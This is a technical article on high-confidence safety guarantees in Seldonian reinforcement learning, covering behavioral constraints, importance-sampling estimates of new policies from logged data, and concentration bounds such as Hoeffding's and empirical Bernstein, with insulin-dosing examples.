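# High-Confidence Safety Guarantees in Seldonian Reinforcement Learning and the Data They Need

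## What a Seldonian algorithm promises

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that keeps the probability of returning a harmful solution below a level set by its user, who also decides what counts as harmful. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, named these algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Asimov's robots obey absolute laws against harming people, and those laws fail, whereas Seldon works with probabilities. The framework applies to regression and classification as well as to reinforcement learning, which deals with sequences of decisions.

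### Policies, trajectories and logged data

In reinforcement learning an agent repeatedly observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, which scores the immediate outcome. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A calculator that sets a diabetic patient's insulin dose before each meal is a policy, for example. One run of decisions from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return of a trajectory is the total of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

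G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so one policy can produce many different returns. The usual goal is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) points out that this goal alone does not account for the safety of the decisions made along the way.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms improve by trial and error. When an error could injure someone, it is safer to learn from logged data alone, which is called offline or batch reinforcement learning. According to *Tutorial H* of the Seldonian Toolkit, an open software library, the user of such an algorithm supplies records of past episodes, a family of policies to search and the constraints that the new policy must meet. The policy that produced the records is called the behavior policy, and a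 new policy under consideration is called the evaluation policy. Because the evaluation policy has not yet been deployed, its return and harm must be estimated from the behavior policy's data, usually by importance sampling, which reweights the old trajectories. These estimates can be wrong by chance, and the Seldonian framework is a way to control the consequences of such errors.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

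The designer of an ordinary learning algorithm starts from a set Θ of possible solutions θ, which in reinforcement learning are policies, and asks for the θ that maximizes an objective f(θ). Thomas and colleagues move the problem up a level. Their Seldonian optimization problem is a search over algorithms:

maximize f(a) over all algorithms a in a set A,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i = 1, …, n.

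Here D is the whole data set, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a outputs when it runs on D, and f now scores algorithms. Each pair (gᵢ, δᵢ) is a behavioral constraint. The function gᵢ measures undesirable behavior, and a solution is unsafe if its value is above zero. δᵢ is the largest probability of an unsafe output that the user will accept. The designer must ensure that the algorithm meets the constraints before anyone applies it, and the user only has to choose g and δ.

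For reinforcement learning, Thomas and colleagues use constraints of the form

g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where H is a trajectory, θ₀ is the behavior policy and r′ is a second reward that the user defines in order to track harm. Suppose the user sets r′ to −1 for any day on which the patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low and to 0 for every other day. The expression then reduces to the probability of a bad day under the new policy minus the probability under the old one. If 3% of days are bad now, a policy that would make it 4% has g = 0.01 and is unsafe, while a policy with 2.9% is safe. "Safe" in this formula means no worse than the present on average, which still leaves plenty of bad days. The user needs to recognize a bad day in the records but does not need to know which policies cause them.

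The probability in the constraint is taken over possible data sets D. A given policy is either unsafe, with g(θ) above zero, or safe, even if nobody knows which, so the probability that it is safe can only be 0 or 1. But if the same patient had lived through a different few months under the same behavior policy, the log would have been different and the algorithm might have returned another policy. With δ = 0.05, if one collected a new log a thousand times and ran the algorithm on each, one would expect at most about 50 of the runs to return an unsafe policy.

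The definition of harm may itself involve a probability, which is separate from δ. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a tumor classifier that counts as safe when its chance of calling a malignant tumor benign is at most 0.1%. The level δ limits how often the training algorithm produces a classifier that exceeds that 0.1%. An earlier version of the work, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), uses this distinction to separate the framework from chance-constrained programming, an older method that restricts the search to solutions with a low probability of harm. To identify those solutions, the user typically has to know the distribution of situations a solution will face, which is unknown for most problems.

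The safety constraint applies to the one solution the algorithm returns, because letting it choose freely among all policies that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ fails when there are many policies. Each unsafe policy has a small chance of looking safe by luck, and an algorithm that searches through all of them may well find one that did. Thomas and colleagues note that the probability of returning an unsafe policy can then reach the smaller of 1 and δ|Θ|, where |Θ| is the number of policies. At δ = 0.05, twenty policies are enough for this value to reach 1.

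### Why a penalty for harm is not enough

A user could instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs and let the algorithm maximize as usual, but the right weight for the penalty, λ, depends on facts the user does not have. Thomas and colleagues show this with a simulated hiring problem, in which an algorithm predicts applicants' aptitudes, mostly between −3 and 3, from the quality of their résumés. Ordinary least squares regression favors one of two groups, with a gap of 0.67 between the groups' average prediction errors, and the gap persists with unlimited data. Adding λ times the gap to the quantity being minimized shrinks the gap, but reducing it to 0.1 on average requires a λ of about 4.9. Half that weight leaves the gap well above 0.1, and double the weight makes the predictions less accurate than necessary. The researchers could find the right λ only because they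 had written the simulation and could draw as much data from it as they liked.

A user of their own algorithm states the limit of 0.1 directly, in units of prediction error. That is convenient, but there is a stronger objection to penalties, which holds even if the user has the perfect λ. The algorithm has to estimate each policy's harm from finite data, and it searches for the policy with the best estimated score. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting bias, known in decision theory as the optimizer's curse, in which the options with the most favorable errors tend to be chosen. If a policy's harm happens not to appear in a small log, the policy incurs no penalty, however large λ is. In the simulated insulin experiments of 2019, an algorithm whose reward penalized low blood sugar still often proposed policies that made it more common.

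Enforcing a limit on harm as a constraint only during training is also not enough. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method for training language models on human preferences, maximizes helpfulness subject to a cap on expected harmfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) observe that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the cap.

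Penalties are useful for harms that a designer can reasonably trade against other goals. Long-term high insulin levels have drawbacks, for example, so a designer can weight the objective to accept slightly worse blood sugar control in exchange for smaller doses. Thomas and colleagues reserve constraints for harms that nobody should trade away, such as an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. A single algorithm can use both penalties and constraints.

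### Candidate, test and "No Solution Found"

Most Seldonian algorithms so far split the data into two parts, so that they test a policy on data that played no role in choosing it. The algorithm uses one part to pick a single candidate policy that it predicts will score well on the objective and pass the safety test. It uses the other part to run the test, which computes a high-confidence upper bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" (NSF). Chittepu and colleagues use the same sequence for language models. Any procedure that satisfies the probability constraint is Seldonian, whether or not it uses this design.

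The guarantee is achievable because the algorithm can return NSF. With a short log, no method can establish with confidence that a new policy is safe, and some requests are impossible to satisfy with any amount of data, such as a demand for two contradictory definitions of fairness. Thomas and colleagues therefore add NSF to the set of solutions and stipulate that g(NSF) ≤ 0, so that it counts as safe. This is sensible when a policy is already in use, because that policy can stay in place. They concede that the framework may not be viable when there is no such fallback and someone must act on a new decision.

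How often an algorithm returns NSF depends on the data. In a regression exercise from UMass Amherst's online tutorials, the algorithm always returns NSF on small data sets. As the data grow, the share of trials that return a solution rises and levels off at about 80%. Researchers have proved that, for a similar algorithm, the probability of returning a solution approaches 1 as the data increase without limit, provided that some solution satisfies every constraint by some margin.

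### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms

An algorithm is Seldonian if it satisfies every behavioral constraint without relying on a false assumption about the distribution of the data. It need not maximize the objective f, since finding the true maximum is generally intractable. Designers typically satisfy the constraints by using concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's, which bound the gap between a sample average and the true mean. These inequalities hold for any distribution that meets minor, checkable conditions, such as a known range for the data.

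A bound that holds for every distribution must cover the worst one, so it tends to be loose, and for some problems passing the safety test takes an impractical amount of data. Thomas and colleagues give this as their reason for allowing a weaker class, quasi-Seldonian algorithms. These use approximate bounds, such as those based on Student's t-test or the bootstrap, whose assumptions are reasonable but strictly false. The t-test, for instance, assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is only roughly true for real data. The probability of an unsafe output is then at most approximately δ. Thomas and colleagues argue that scientists routinely rely on the same approximations, even in high-risk medical research.

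The argument from custom is only as good as the approximation in the case at hand. They acknowledge that a designer could use the prefix "quasi-" to hide an absurd assumption, so they ask researchers to state every assumption that a quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on. They also say that a designer may not call a t-test algorithm Seldonian by declaring it only for normally distributed averages, when the averages it will be applied to in practice are not normally distributed.

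### What δ does not limit

Since NSF counts as safe, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian for every δ. Thomas and colleagues accept this and rely on the objective f to give such a useless algorithm a low score. Counting NSF as safe also affects algorithms that do return policies.

Suppose an algorithm returns NSF on 90% of data sets, a safe new policy on 6% and an unsafe one on 4%. The probability of an unsafe output is 0.04, so the algorithm meets δ = 0.05. But it returns a new policy on only 10% of data sets, so 40% of the policies it returns are unsafe.

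Suppose the candidate policy is unsafe on 80% of data sets, and the safety test wrongly passes an unsafe candidate 5% of the time, as its design allows. The algorithm then returns an unsafe policy on 4% of data sets. If the other 20% of candidates are safe, but the log is so short that only 30% of them pass, the algorithm returns a safe policy on 6%. So 40% of the policies it returns are unsafe even though the test works as specified, because safe candidates are scarce and the test rejects most of them. The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where a fairly accurate test can still produce mostly false alarms.

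In general, the share of returned policies that are unsafe can be as high as δ divided by the probability of returning a policy. For δ = 0.05 and a return rate of 80%, this ceiling is about 6%, close to δ. It rises to 50% at a return rate of 10%, and to 100% at 5% or below, where the guarantee alone gives no assurance about a returned policy. A user with one log and one returned policy usually does not know the return rate. Prinster and colleagues describe Seldonian algorithms as certifying, with high probability, that any solution they return meets the constraints, which is correct only if "solution" includes NSF.

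The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of a violation. A policy that adds one bad day a year and a policy that adds one a week both have g above zero, so each counts as one failure. Prinster and colleagues' own method instead limits the expected loss. Large harms raise this average more than small ones, but it can stay within the limit despite occasional violations. They consider neither kind of guarantee strictly better.

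Finally, the guarantee applies to each constraint separately. With two constraints at δ = 0.05 each, the probability of violating at least one can be as high as 0.10. A user who wants a single δ to cover both can combine them, as the 2017 paper shows, by letting g equal 0 when both original conditions hold and 1 when either fails. A designer can also run each test at δ/2, as Thomas and colleagues do when they bound the gap in the hiring example from above and below. Some later methods build in the joint requirement. In *SNPL*, Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) call a policy safe only if it achieves all the desired changes in outcomes at once, with high probability.

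## Estimating a new policy from old data

A safety test for a regression model can run the model on held-out records and measure its errors directly. This does not work for a new policy, as UMass' *Advanced Topics* tutorial explains, because the new policy would have taken different actions and produced different records. A patient's log records the blood sugar that followed the old insulin doses, not what new doses would have caused. Off-policy evaluation is the task of predicting one policy's results from another policy's data.

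### Importance sampling

The probability of a trajectory h under a policy π has two parts. One is the chance of everything the environment does, such as how the patient's body responds. The other is the chance that the policy takes the recorded actions:

P(h | π) = (environment's part) × π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T).

Nobody knows the environment's part, but it is the same for the behavior policy π_b and the evaluation policy π_e, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

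w(h) = P(h | π_e) / P(h | π_b) = the product over t = 1, …, T of π_e(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t).

This ratio is the importance weight. It is above 1 for trajectories that the evaluation policy would produce more often than the behavior policy, and below 1 for the others. The importance-weighted return is the weight times the return G(h). Its average over logs from the behavior policy is

E_b[wG] = Σ P(h | π_b) × [P(h | π_e) / P(h | π_b)] × G(h) = Σ P(h | π_e) G(h) = E_e[G],

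where the sums run over all trajectories. Each logged trajectory therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the evaluation policy's expected return, and so does the mean over the whole log. Setting G to 1 shows that the weights themselves average 1. The calculation requires the action probabilities of both policies but no model of the environment. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, proves that it also works when s_t is only a partial observation of the true situation, as a glucose reading is, so long as both policies choose on the basis of that observation.

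Suppose a patient takes either a low or a standard dose before each of three meals. The behavior policy picks each dose with probability 0.5, while the evaluation policy picks the low dose with probability 0.9. On one logged day, the doses were low, standard and low, and the rewards were 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, for a return of 0.7. The three ratios are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Their product is 0.648, so the importance-weighted return is 0.648 × 0.7, or about 0.45.

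Such estimates are right on average, which is easy to check with a simpler return that is 1 if all three doses are low and 0 otherwise. The evaluation policy's expected return is then 0.9³ = 0.729. One logged day in eight has three low doses, and its weight is 1.8³ = 5.832, so the average estimate is 5.832/8 = 0.729. But no single estimate is close to 0.729, because seven in eight are 0 and the rest are 5.832.

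### Actions missing from the log

Importance sampling can only reweight trajectories that the behavior policy can produce. The proof above therefore relies on the support condition that the behavior policy gives an action positive probability wherever the evaluation policy does.

If the evaluation policy sometimes chooses a dose that the behavior policy never gives, no division by zero occurs, because no logged trajectory contains that dose. But the average now leaves out every trajectory that only the evaluation policy can produce:

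E_b[wG] = Σ P(h | π_e) G(h), over trajectories with P(h | π_b) > 0, which is at most E_e[G].

The inequality holds because each missing term is a probability times a return, and neither is negative. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this argument to show that a lower bound on the expected importance-weighted return is also a lower bound on the evaluation policy's expected return. In effect, the estimate assigns a return of zero, the worst possible, to every trajectory that the log could not contain. If returns could be negative, omitting these trajectories could leave out losses and make the estimate too high.

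The bound remains valid, but it may be too low to be useful. A dosing calculator usually gives the same dose in the same situation, so in its log, only trajectories on which the new policy repeats the old doses count toward the new policy's estimate. Some randomness in the behavior policy avoids this problem. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that operators of one-step systems such as recommenders often add a little randomness so that they can use their logs for importance sampling.

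### Skewed estimates and long horizons

The weight has one factor per decision, so the weights spread out quickly as the trajectory length, or horizon, grows. With the same two policies but 20 doses instead of three, the largest possible weight is 1.8²⁰, about 127,000. Only the trajectory with 20 low doses has this weight. The evaluation policy produces it 12% of the time, but it makes up only about one in a million logged trajectories. A typical logged trajectory, with ten doses of each kind, has a weight of about 0.00004. About 98% of logged trajectories have a weight below 1, and the rare large weights bring the average up to 1.

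Because of this skew, a short log usually gives an underestimate. The evaluation policy chooses 18 or more low doses in about 68% of trajectories, but only one logged trajectory in 5,000 has that many. A log of 1,000 trajectories has an 82% chance of containing no such trajectory.

The mean squared weight measures the spread. For a single decision it is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, and for 20 independent decisions it is 1.64²⁰, about 19,800. If every return is close to 1, the standard deviation of one estimate is then about 140. Averaging 10,000 trajectories reduces it to 1.4, which is still more than the width of the true value's possible range, 0 to 1. However tight the inequality behind it, a valid confidence bound computed from these estimates must either leave a wide margin or discount the largest weights, which lowers the estimate.

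The growth depends on how far the two policies differ as well as on the horizon. For a behavior policy that chooses between two actions at random, the mean squared weight is:

| Evaluation policy | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 2.10 | 19.5 | 1,670 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 11.9 | 19,800 | 55 billion |

Evaluating a small change of policy therefore takes little data, even over 50 steps. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) measures how informative the logged data are by an effective sample size, the number of logged trajectories divided by the mean squared weight. By this rough guide, 100,000 trajectories in the 20-dose example are about as informative as five from the evaluation policy itself. With continuous actions, the variance of the weights can be infinite. *Sample complexity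 of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) states that, for policies that draw their actions from a normal distribution, this variance is finite only if the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's.

Experiments show the same skew. Thomas used 500,000 trajectories from a random policy on a gridworld, a small maze with up to 100 moves per episode, to evaluate a better policy. The average importance-weighted return was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual estimates were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The action probabilities allowed estimates as large as about 10⁶⁰, so a bound that depends on the possible range of the estimates is almost useless here.

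Estimates were much worse when data from a mediocre policy was used to evaluate a near-optimal one. The near-optimal policy followed one particular trajectory half the time, but that trajectory had a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁷ under the mediocre policy and never appeared in 4 million logged episodes. When Thomas compared two nearly deterministic policies that favored the same actions, the estimates were good, at least when the slightly less deterministic policy generated the data.

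The sample variance computed from a log can also be much smaller than the true variance of the estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the true variance rises from 73,000 at 32 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. In 100,000 simulated episodes, the sample variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the trajectories that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear.

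### Per-decision and weighted estimates

Per-decision importance sampling reduces the variance by dropping factors that cannot matter. A dose at dinner has no effect on the reward after breakfast, so the breakfast reward needs only the breakfast ratio. The estimate multiplies each reward by the ratios up to that point. For the three-meal day above, the cumulative weights are 1.8, 0.36 and 0.648, and the estimate is

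1.8 × 0.3 + 0.36 × 0.1 + 0.648 × 0.3 ≈ 0.77,

compared with 0.45 from ordinary importance sampling. Both methods are unbiased. On the gridworld, the per-decision estimates ranged only from about 0.8 to 1.6.

The per-decision method has two limitations in a safety test. First, if some rewards are negative, a large weight on one of them can make the estimate very negative. In the gridworld the lowest possible value was about −10⁵⁸, which makes lower bounds that depend on the range useless. Thomas therefore subtracts the smallest possible reward from every reward before weighting and adds the total back afterwards. The resulting estimate is nonnegative and unbiased, and it still errs on the low side when the support condition fails. But most of the gain over ordinary importance sampling disappears. In the same gridworld comparison, the mean squared error was 72% of ordinary importance sampling's.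 Second, the method gives no improvement when the only reward comes at the end, as with a label that marks a whole day as harmful or harmless.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

(w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

This is a weighted average of the logged returns, so if they all lie between 0 and 1, it does too, however large any single weight is. In most of Thomas's experiments, its error was several orders of magnitude lower than that of ordinary importance sampling. However, it is biased. With only one trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is that trajectory's return, which describes the behavior policy. The bias shrinks as the log grows, but this can be very slow when the horizon is long. In the near-optimal gridworld case, the weighted estimates were still close to the old policy's 0.90 after 4 million episodes,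 although the new policy's true value was 0.97.

If the new policy is worse than the old one, the bias makes its estimated return too high. When Thomas used weighted estimates with the bootstrap to evaluate such a policy, the average "lower bound" from small logs was above the policy's true return. Thomas considers this tolerable because the bound still tended to be below the old policy's return, so it would rarely lead to a worse policy being certified as an improvement. This reasoning holds only if the new policy must beat the old policy's return. If the user instead sets a fixed minimum that the old policy meets and the new one does not, the new policy can still pass the test because the bound is biased toward the old policy's return.

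Missing support adds another error, which more data does not remove. Suppose the evaluation policy picks two actions equally often, one worth 0 and the other worth 1, and the log contains only the second. The true expected return is 0.5. Ordinary importance sampling gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, but the weighted estimate is 1 however much data there is. Weighted estimates are therefore suitable for ranking candidate policies, where a mistake lowers performance, and for approximate tests, but not for exact tests.

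### Doubly robust estimates

Another way to reduce variance is a control variate, a quantity with a known average that rises and falls with the noise in the estimate. Subtracting its deviation from that average removes some of the noise without adding bias. The doubly robust estimator builds a control variate from a model that predicts rewards. For a single decision it is

V̂(s) + w × (r − R̂(s, a)),

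where R̂ is the model's prediction for the action taken and V̂ is its average prediction under the evaluation policy. The weight now multiplies only the model's error. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for the low dose and 0.5 for the standard one, so that V̂ = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. A logged low dose with a reward of 0.75 gives 0.77 + 1.8 × (−0.05) = 0.68, and a standard dose with a reward of 0.5 gives 0.77. Ordinary importance sampling would give 1.35 and 0.10.

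*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extends this estimator to sequences by applying the formula at every step, with an estimate of all later rewards in place of the single reward. Jiang and Li prove that the extended estimator is unbiased even if the model is wrong, as long as the model comes from separate data. In their experiments on safe policy improvement, using it instead of importance sampling let an agent accept good policies more readily without accepting more bad ones.

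A good model does not remove the effect of the horizon, though. Jiang and Li show that even a perfect model corrects only for the randomness of the logged actions. The squared weights still multiply the randomness of rewards and of the environment's responses. Jiang and Xie accordingly group weighted and doubly robust estimators with ordinary importance sampling, since their data requirements grow in a similar way.

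The doubly robust estimator also loses the protection against missing support. If an action never appears in the log, the model's prediction for it stays in the estimate uncorrected. If the model overestimates the return from an untried dose, the estimate can be too high, and a lower bound computed from it can exceed the policy's true expected return.

### Weighting states instead of action sequences

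Much of the variance in importance sampling comes from treating every sequence of actions as a separate case. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment that never changes, where the behavior policy picks between two actions at random. A modest log is enough to estimate the value of each action, yet if the evaluation policy always picks the same action, the variance of importance sampling grows exponentially with the horizon. Marginalized importance sampling avoids this by comparing how often each policy visits a given situation and takes a given action there. According to the economics survey, its error grows only polynomially with the horizon.

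The drawback for a safety guarantee is that these visit frequencies depend on the environment, so the user has to estimate the weights instead of calculating them from known action probabilities. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026), which uses this method, adds that the estimate is still imprecise when the evaluation policy often visits situation-action pairs that are rare in the log.

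The method also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Otherwise, the amount of data needed can unavoidably grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Jajoo (2026) proves this in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* with a deliberately difficult example. An agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical, and only a noisy reward at the end depends on the lane. Two of the three actions are gates that reset the lane. The evaluation policy never uses a gate, so its return depends on where its first move leads. A logged episode is informative about this only if it also avoided every gate. The behavior policy takes each action with probability at least one in six, but each extra step reduces the share of informative episodes by a third.

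The task is to tell whether the evaluation policy's expected return is 1/4 or 3/4, with a 10% chance of error. Even the best possible estimator needs 43 logged episodes when each episode lasts 4 steps, and 143,982 when each lasts 24. Seven episodes from the evaluation policy itself would be enough at any episode length.

### Turning harm into a return

A safety constraint usually requires an upper bound on harm, but the argument about missing support gives a lower bound on a nonnegative return. To convert one into the other, the user can rescale the harm C of a trajectory to lie between 0 and 1 and define the return as G = 1 − C. If L is a lower bound on the expected value of G, then 1 − L is an upper bound on the expected harm, with the same confidence. For example, if C is 1 on a day with dangerously low blood sugar and 0 otherwise, a 95% lower bound of 0.972 on the expected value of G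 gives a 95% upper bound of 2.8% on the share of such days.

The insulin constraint described earlier gave bad days a reward of −1 and other days 0. With these rewards, the estimate treats a trajectory missing from the log as harmless, so a policy that uses untried doses looks safer than it is. Adding 1 to both rewards, which makes them 0 and 1, leaves the comparison between two policies unchanged, but the estimate then treats the missing trajectory as harmful.

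Thomas recommends reversing and shifting the returns before applying the importance weights, which gives w(1 − C), rather than afterward, which gives 1 − wC. Both have the same average when the support condition holds. The first is never negative, and its rare extreme values are all high, so they loosen a lower bound only a little. The second can fall far below zero when a harmful trajectory has a large weight. A short log may contain no such trajectory even if the policy is unsafe, so not finding one is weak evidence of safety.

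The first option is noisier when harm is rare. If the log contains no bad days and the weights average 0.8, the estimate of 1 − C is 0.8, which implies that 20% of days would be bad. In the 20-dose example, if 3% of trajectories are harmful whatever the doses, the mean square of w(1 − C) is about 19,200, while that of wC is about 600. Subtracting w − 1 as a control variate could remove this extra noise, since the weights have an expected value of 1. But the result is 1 − wC, which brings back the extreme low values and the optimism about untried doses.

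## Hoeffding's inequality and other exact bounds

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the importance-weighted returns computed from a log of n trajectories. If the support condition holds, each has expected value μ, the evaluation policy's expected return. A safety test needs a number L, computed from the log, that exceeds μ with probability at most δ. An exact bound achieves this at every sample size, under conditions the user can check. Most exact bounds subtract a margin from the sample mean X̄, and the margin shrinks as n grows. They differ mainly in how strongly the margin depends on b, the largest possible importance-weighted return.

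### Why the values need a limit

In 1956 Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved that no useful bound on a mean exists for data that could take any value. Suppose a log contains 1,000 numbers, all between 0 and 1. They may come from a distribution that never leaves this range, or from one that is the same except that it produces −1 billion once in a million draws. The second distribution has a mean of about −1,000, yet 99.9% of logs of this length don't contain the rare value. A lower bound that is valid for both distributions must therefore usually lie below about −1,000, even when the data come from the first. The same argument applies to any number in place of −1,000, because the rare value could be even lower.

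Importance-weighted returns avoid this problem if the returns lie between 0 and 1, because the estimates then cannot be negative. Rare values missing from the log can only raise μ, so a lower bound stays valid. An upper bound on μ would require an upper limit on the estimates, because missing values could otherwise raise μ above the bound.

Large values still matter for a lower bound, because a log can contain too many of them by chance. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 for one trajectory in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, so that μ = 0.1. A log of 1,000 trajectories has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one of the large values, which makes its sample mean 1 or more. Because this chance exceeds δ = 0.05, a valid bound has to allow for such logs.

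### Hoeffding's inequality

Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − b√(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The proof limits the chance that the sample mean exceeds μ by t or more. It relies on Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its expected value with probability at most 1/k. Hoeffding applied this to the exponential of s times the summed deviations from μ, for a positive constant s. For a variable between 0 and b, the expected value of exp(s(X − μ)) is at most exp(s²b²/8), and for independent variables these factors multiply. Hence

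Pr(X̄ − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−nst + ns²b²/8).

The right side is smallest at s = 4t/b², where it equals exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin.

In the earlier three-dose example, the estimate is 5.832 for a trajectory with three low doses and 0 for any other, and μ is 0.729. If a log of 1,000 trajectories contains exactly the expected 125 with three low doses, the sample mean is also 0.729, Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 is 0.226, and the lower bound is 0.503.

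Hoeffding's inequality requires independent values and a known range. The values can have different distributions, so the log can combine trajectories from several behavior policies. If trajectory i has its own largest possible value bᵢ, the average of the bᵢ² replaces b² in the formula.

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it has to cover the worst distribution on the range. Its margin is sized for the highest variance a variable between 0 and b can have, b²/4, which occurs when the variable is at each end half the time. Importance-weighted returns have a mean of at most 1, so when b is large they can only rarely be close to b, and their variance is far below b²/4.

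### Using the sample variance

Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published a bound in 2009 that uses the variance in the log, V, in place of the worst case. It is called an empirical Bernstein inequality, after an older inequality that requires the true variance:

μ ≥ X̄ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first margin reflects the spread of the data. The second allows for the possibility that the log contains too few rare large values, which would make V too small. The logarithm contains 2/δ because the proof splits the permitted error probability between the mean and the variance. The largest possible value b is now divided by n rather than by √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as the log grows.

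The gain over Hoeffding's inequality depends on the data. In the three-dose log, V is 3.72 and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.513, only slightly better than Hoeffding's 0.503. The gain is larger if the two policies are identical, so that every weight is 1 and b is 1, and all 1,000 returns equal 0.7. The sample variance is then zero, and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.691, compared with Hoeffding's 0.661.

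This inequality also requires independence but not identical distributions. It does need one range for all the values, which can be a drawback when the log combines several behavior policies. Thomas gives an example with 100 values, of which 99 cannot exceed 0.1 and one could reach 100. At δ = 0.05, the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound is 8.7. Hoeffding's whole margin is about 1.2. (The dissertation prints 0.01 for Hoeffding, because the formula there divides by n once too often.)

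### Using the whole sample distribution

T. W. Anderson proposed a bound in 1969 that uses every value in the log instead of only their mean and variance. It starts from the fact that the share of sampled values below any given point is close to the true probability of a value below that point. Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

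at every point at once. Anderson's bound is the lowest mean of any distribution that stays within this distance of the sample.

For nonnegative values, the lowest mean comes from moving a fraction ε of the probability from the top of the sample to zero. With 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.043, so the user replaces the 43 largest estimates with zeros and takes the average. In the three-dose log, this leaves 82 of the 125 high values and gives a bound of 0.479.

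Anderson's bound does not depend on the possible range b. This helps a lot when b is far above anything in the log, and less otherwise. With 1,000 returns of exactly 0.7, Anderson's bound is 0.670, lower than the empirical Bernstein bound, because the method discards 4.3% of the data even when all the returns are identical.

The formula above allows for errors in both directions, but a lower bound needs to allow for only one. The one-sided version of Massart's result replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(1/δ). Anderson's bound is then never below Hoeffding's, because each discarded value is at most b, so discarding lowers the estimate by at most b times ε, the amount Hoeffding's bound subtracts. In the three-dose log, the two bounds are equal.

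Anderson's bound requires values that are identically distributed as well as independent. A log from a single behavior policy satisfies this, but a log from several generally does not, because each policy gives the weights a different distribution.

### Capping large returns

In their 2015 paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues combined the strengths of these two approaches. They replace each importance-weighted return by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), where c is a fixed cap, and apply the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values. When every trajectory has the same cap, the result is

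μ ≥ Ȳ − √(2V_Y ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and V_Y are the mean and variance of the capped values. The cap has taken the place of b.

Capping keeps a lower bound valid because Yᵢ is never larger than Xᵢ. The expected capped value is therefore at most μ, so any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on μ. The same reasoning covers missing support, which lowers the expected value of Xᵢ. The reasoning does not work for upper bounds, because capping reduces the large values that could raise μ above the bound.

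The cap c should be low enough to keep the range term small but high enough to preserve most of the mean. In tests on a skewed distribution with a mean of 100, Thomas found that the best cap changed with the sample size and that setting it too high was especially harmful when there were few samples.

If the user chooses c by trying many values on the log and keeping the highest bound, that bound can fail more often than δ allows, as with a free search over policies. The proof also no longer holds, because a cap computed from all the data makes the capped values depend on one another. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the trajectories at random. For each possible c, they compute the mean and variance of the capped values in this small part, then use them in the formula with the size of the other part to predict the bound that the remaining 19/20 will give. They choose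 the c with the highest predicted bound and compute the actual bound from the remaining data alone. Since μ is at most 1, they never let c fall below 1.

The fraction 1/20 came from preliminary experiments. Thomas's dissertation uses 1/5 instead because this wastes at most 20% of the data. It leaves the best split as an open problem.

Léon Bottou and colleagues had independently proposed a similar method in 2013. They set every importance weight at least as large as the fifth-largest in the log to zero, then applied the empirical Bernstein inequality with the fifth-largest weight as the range. Setting a large weight to zero loses more than capping it. Because the threshold comes from the same data as the bound, Thomas classifies their method as approximate.

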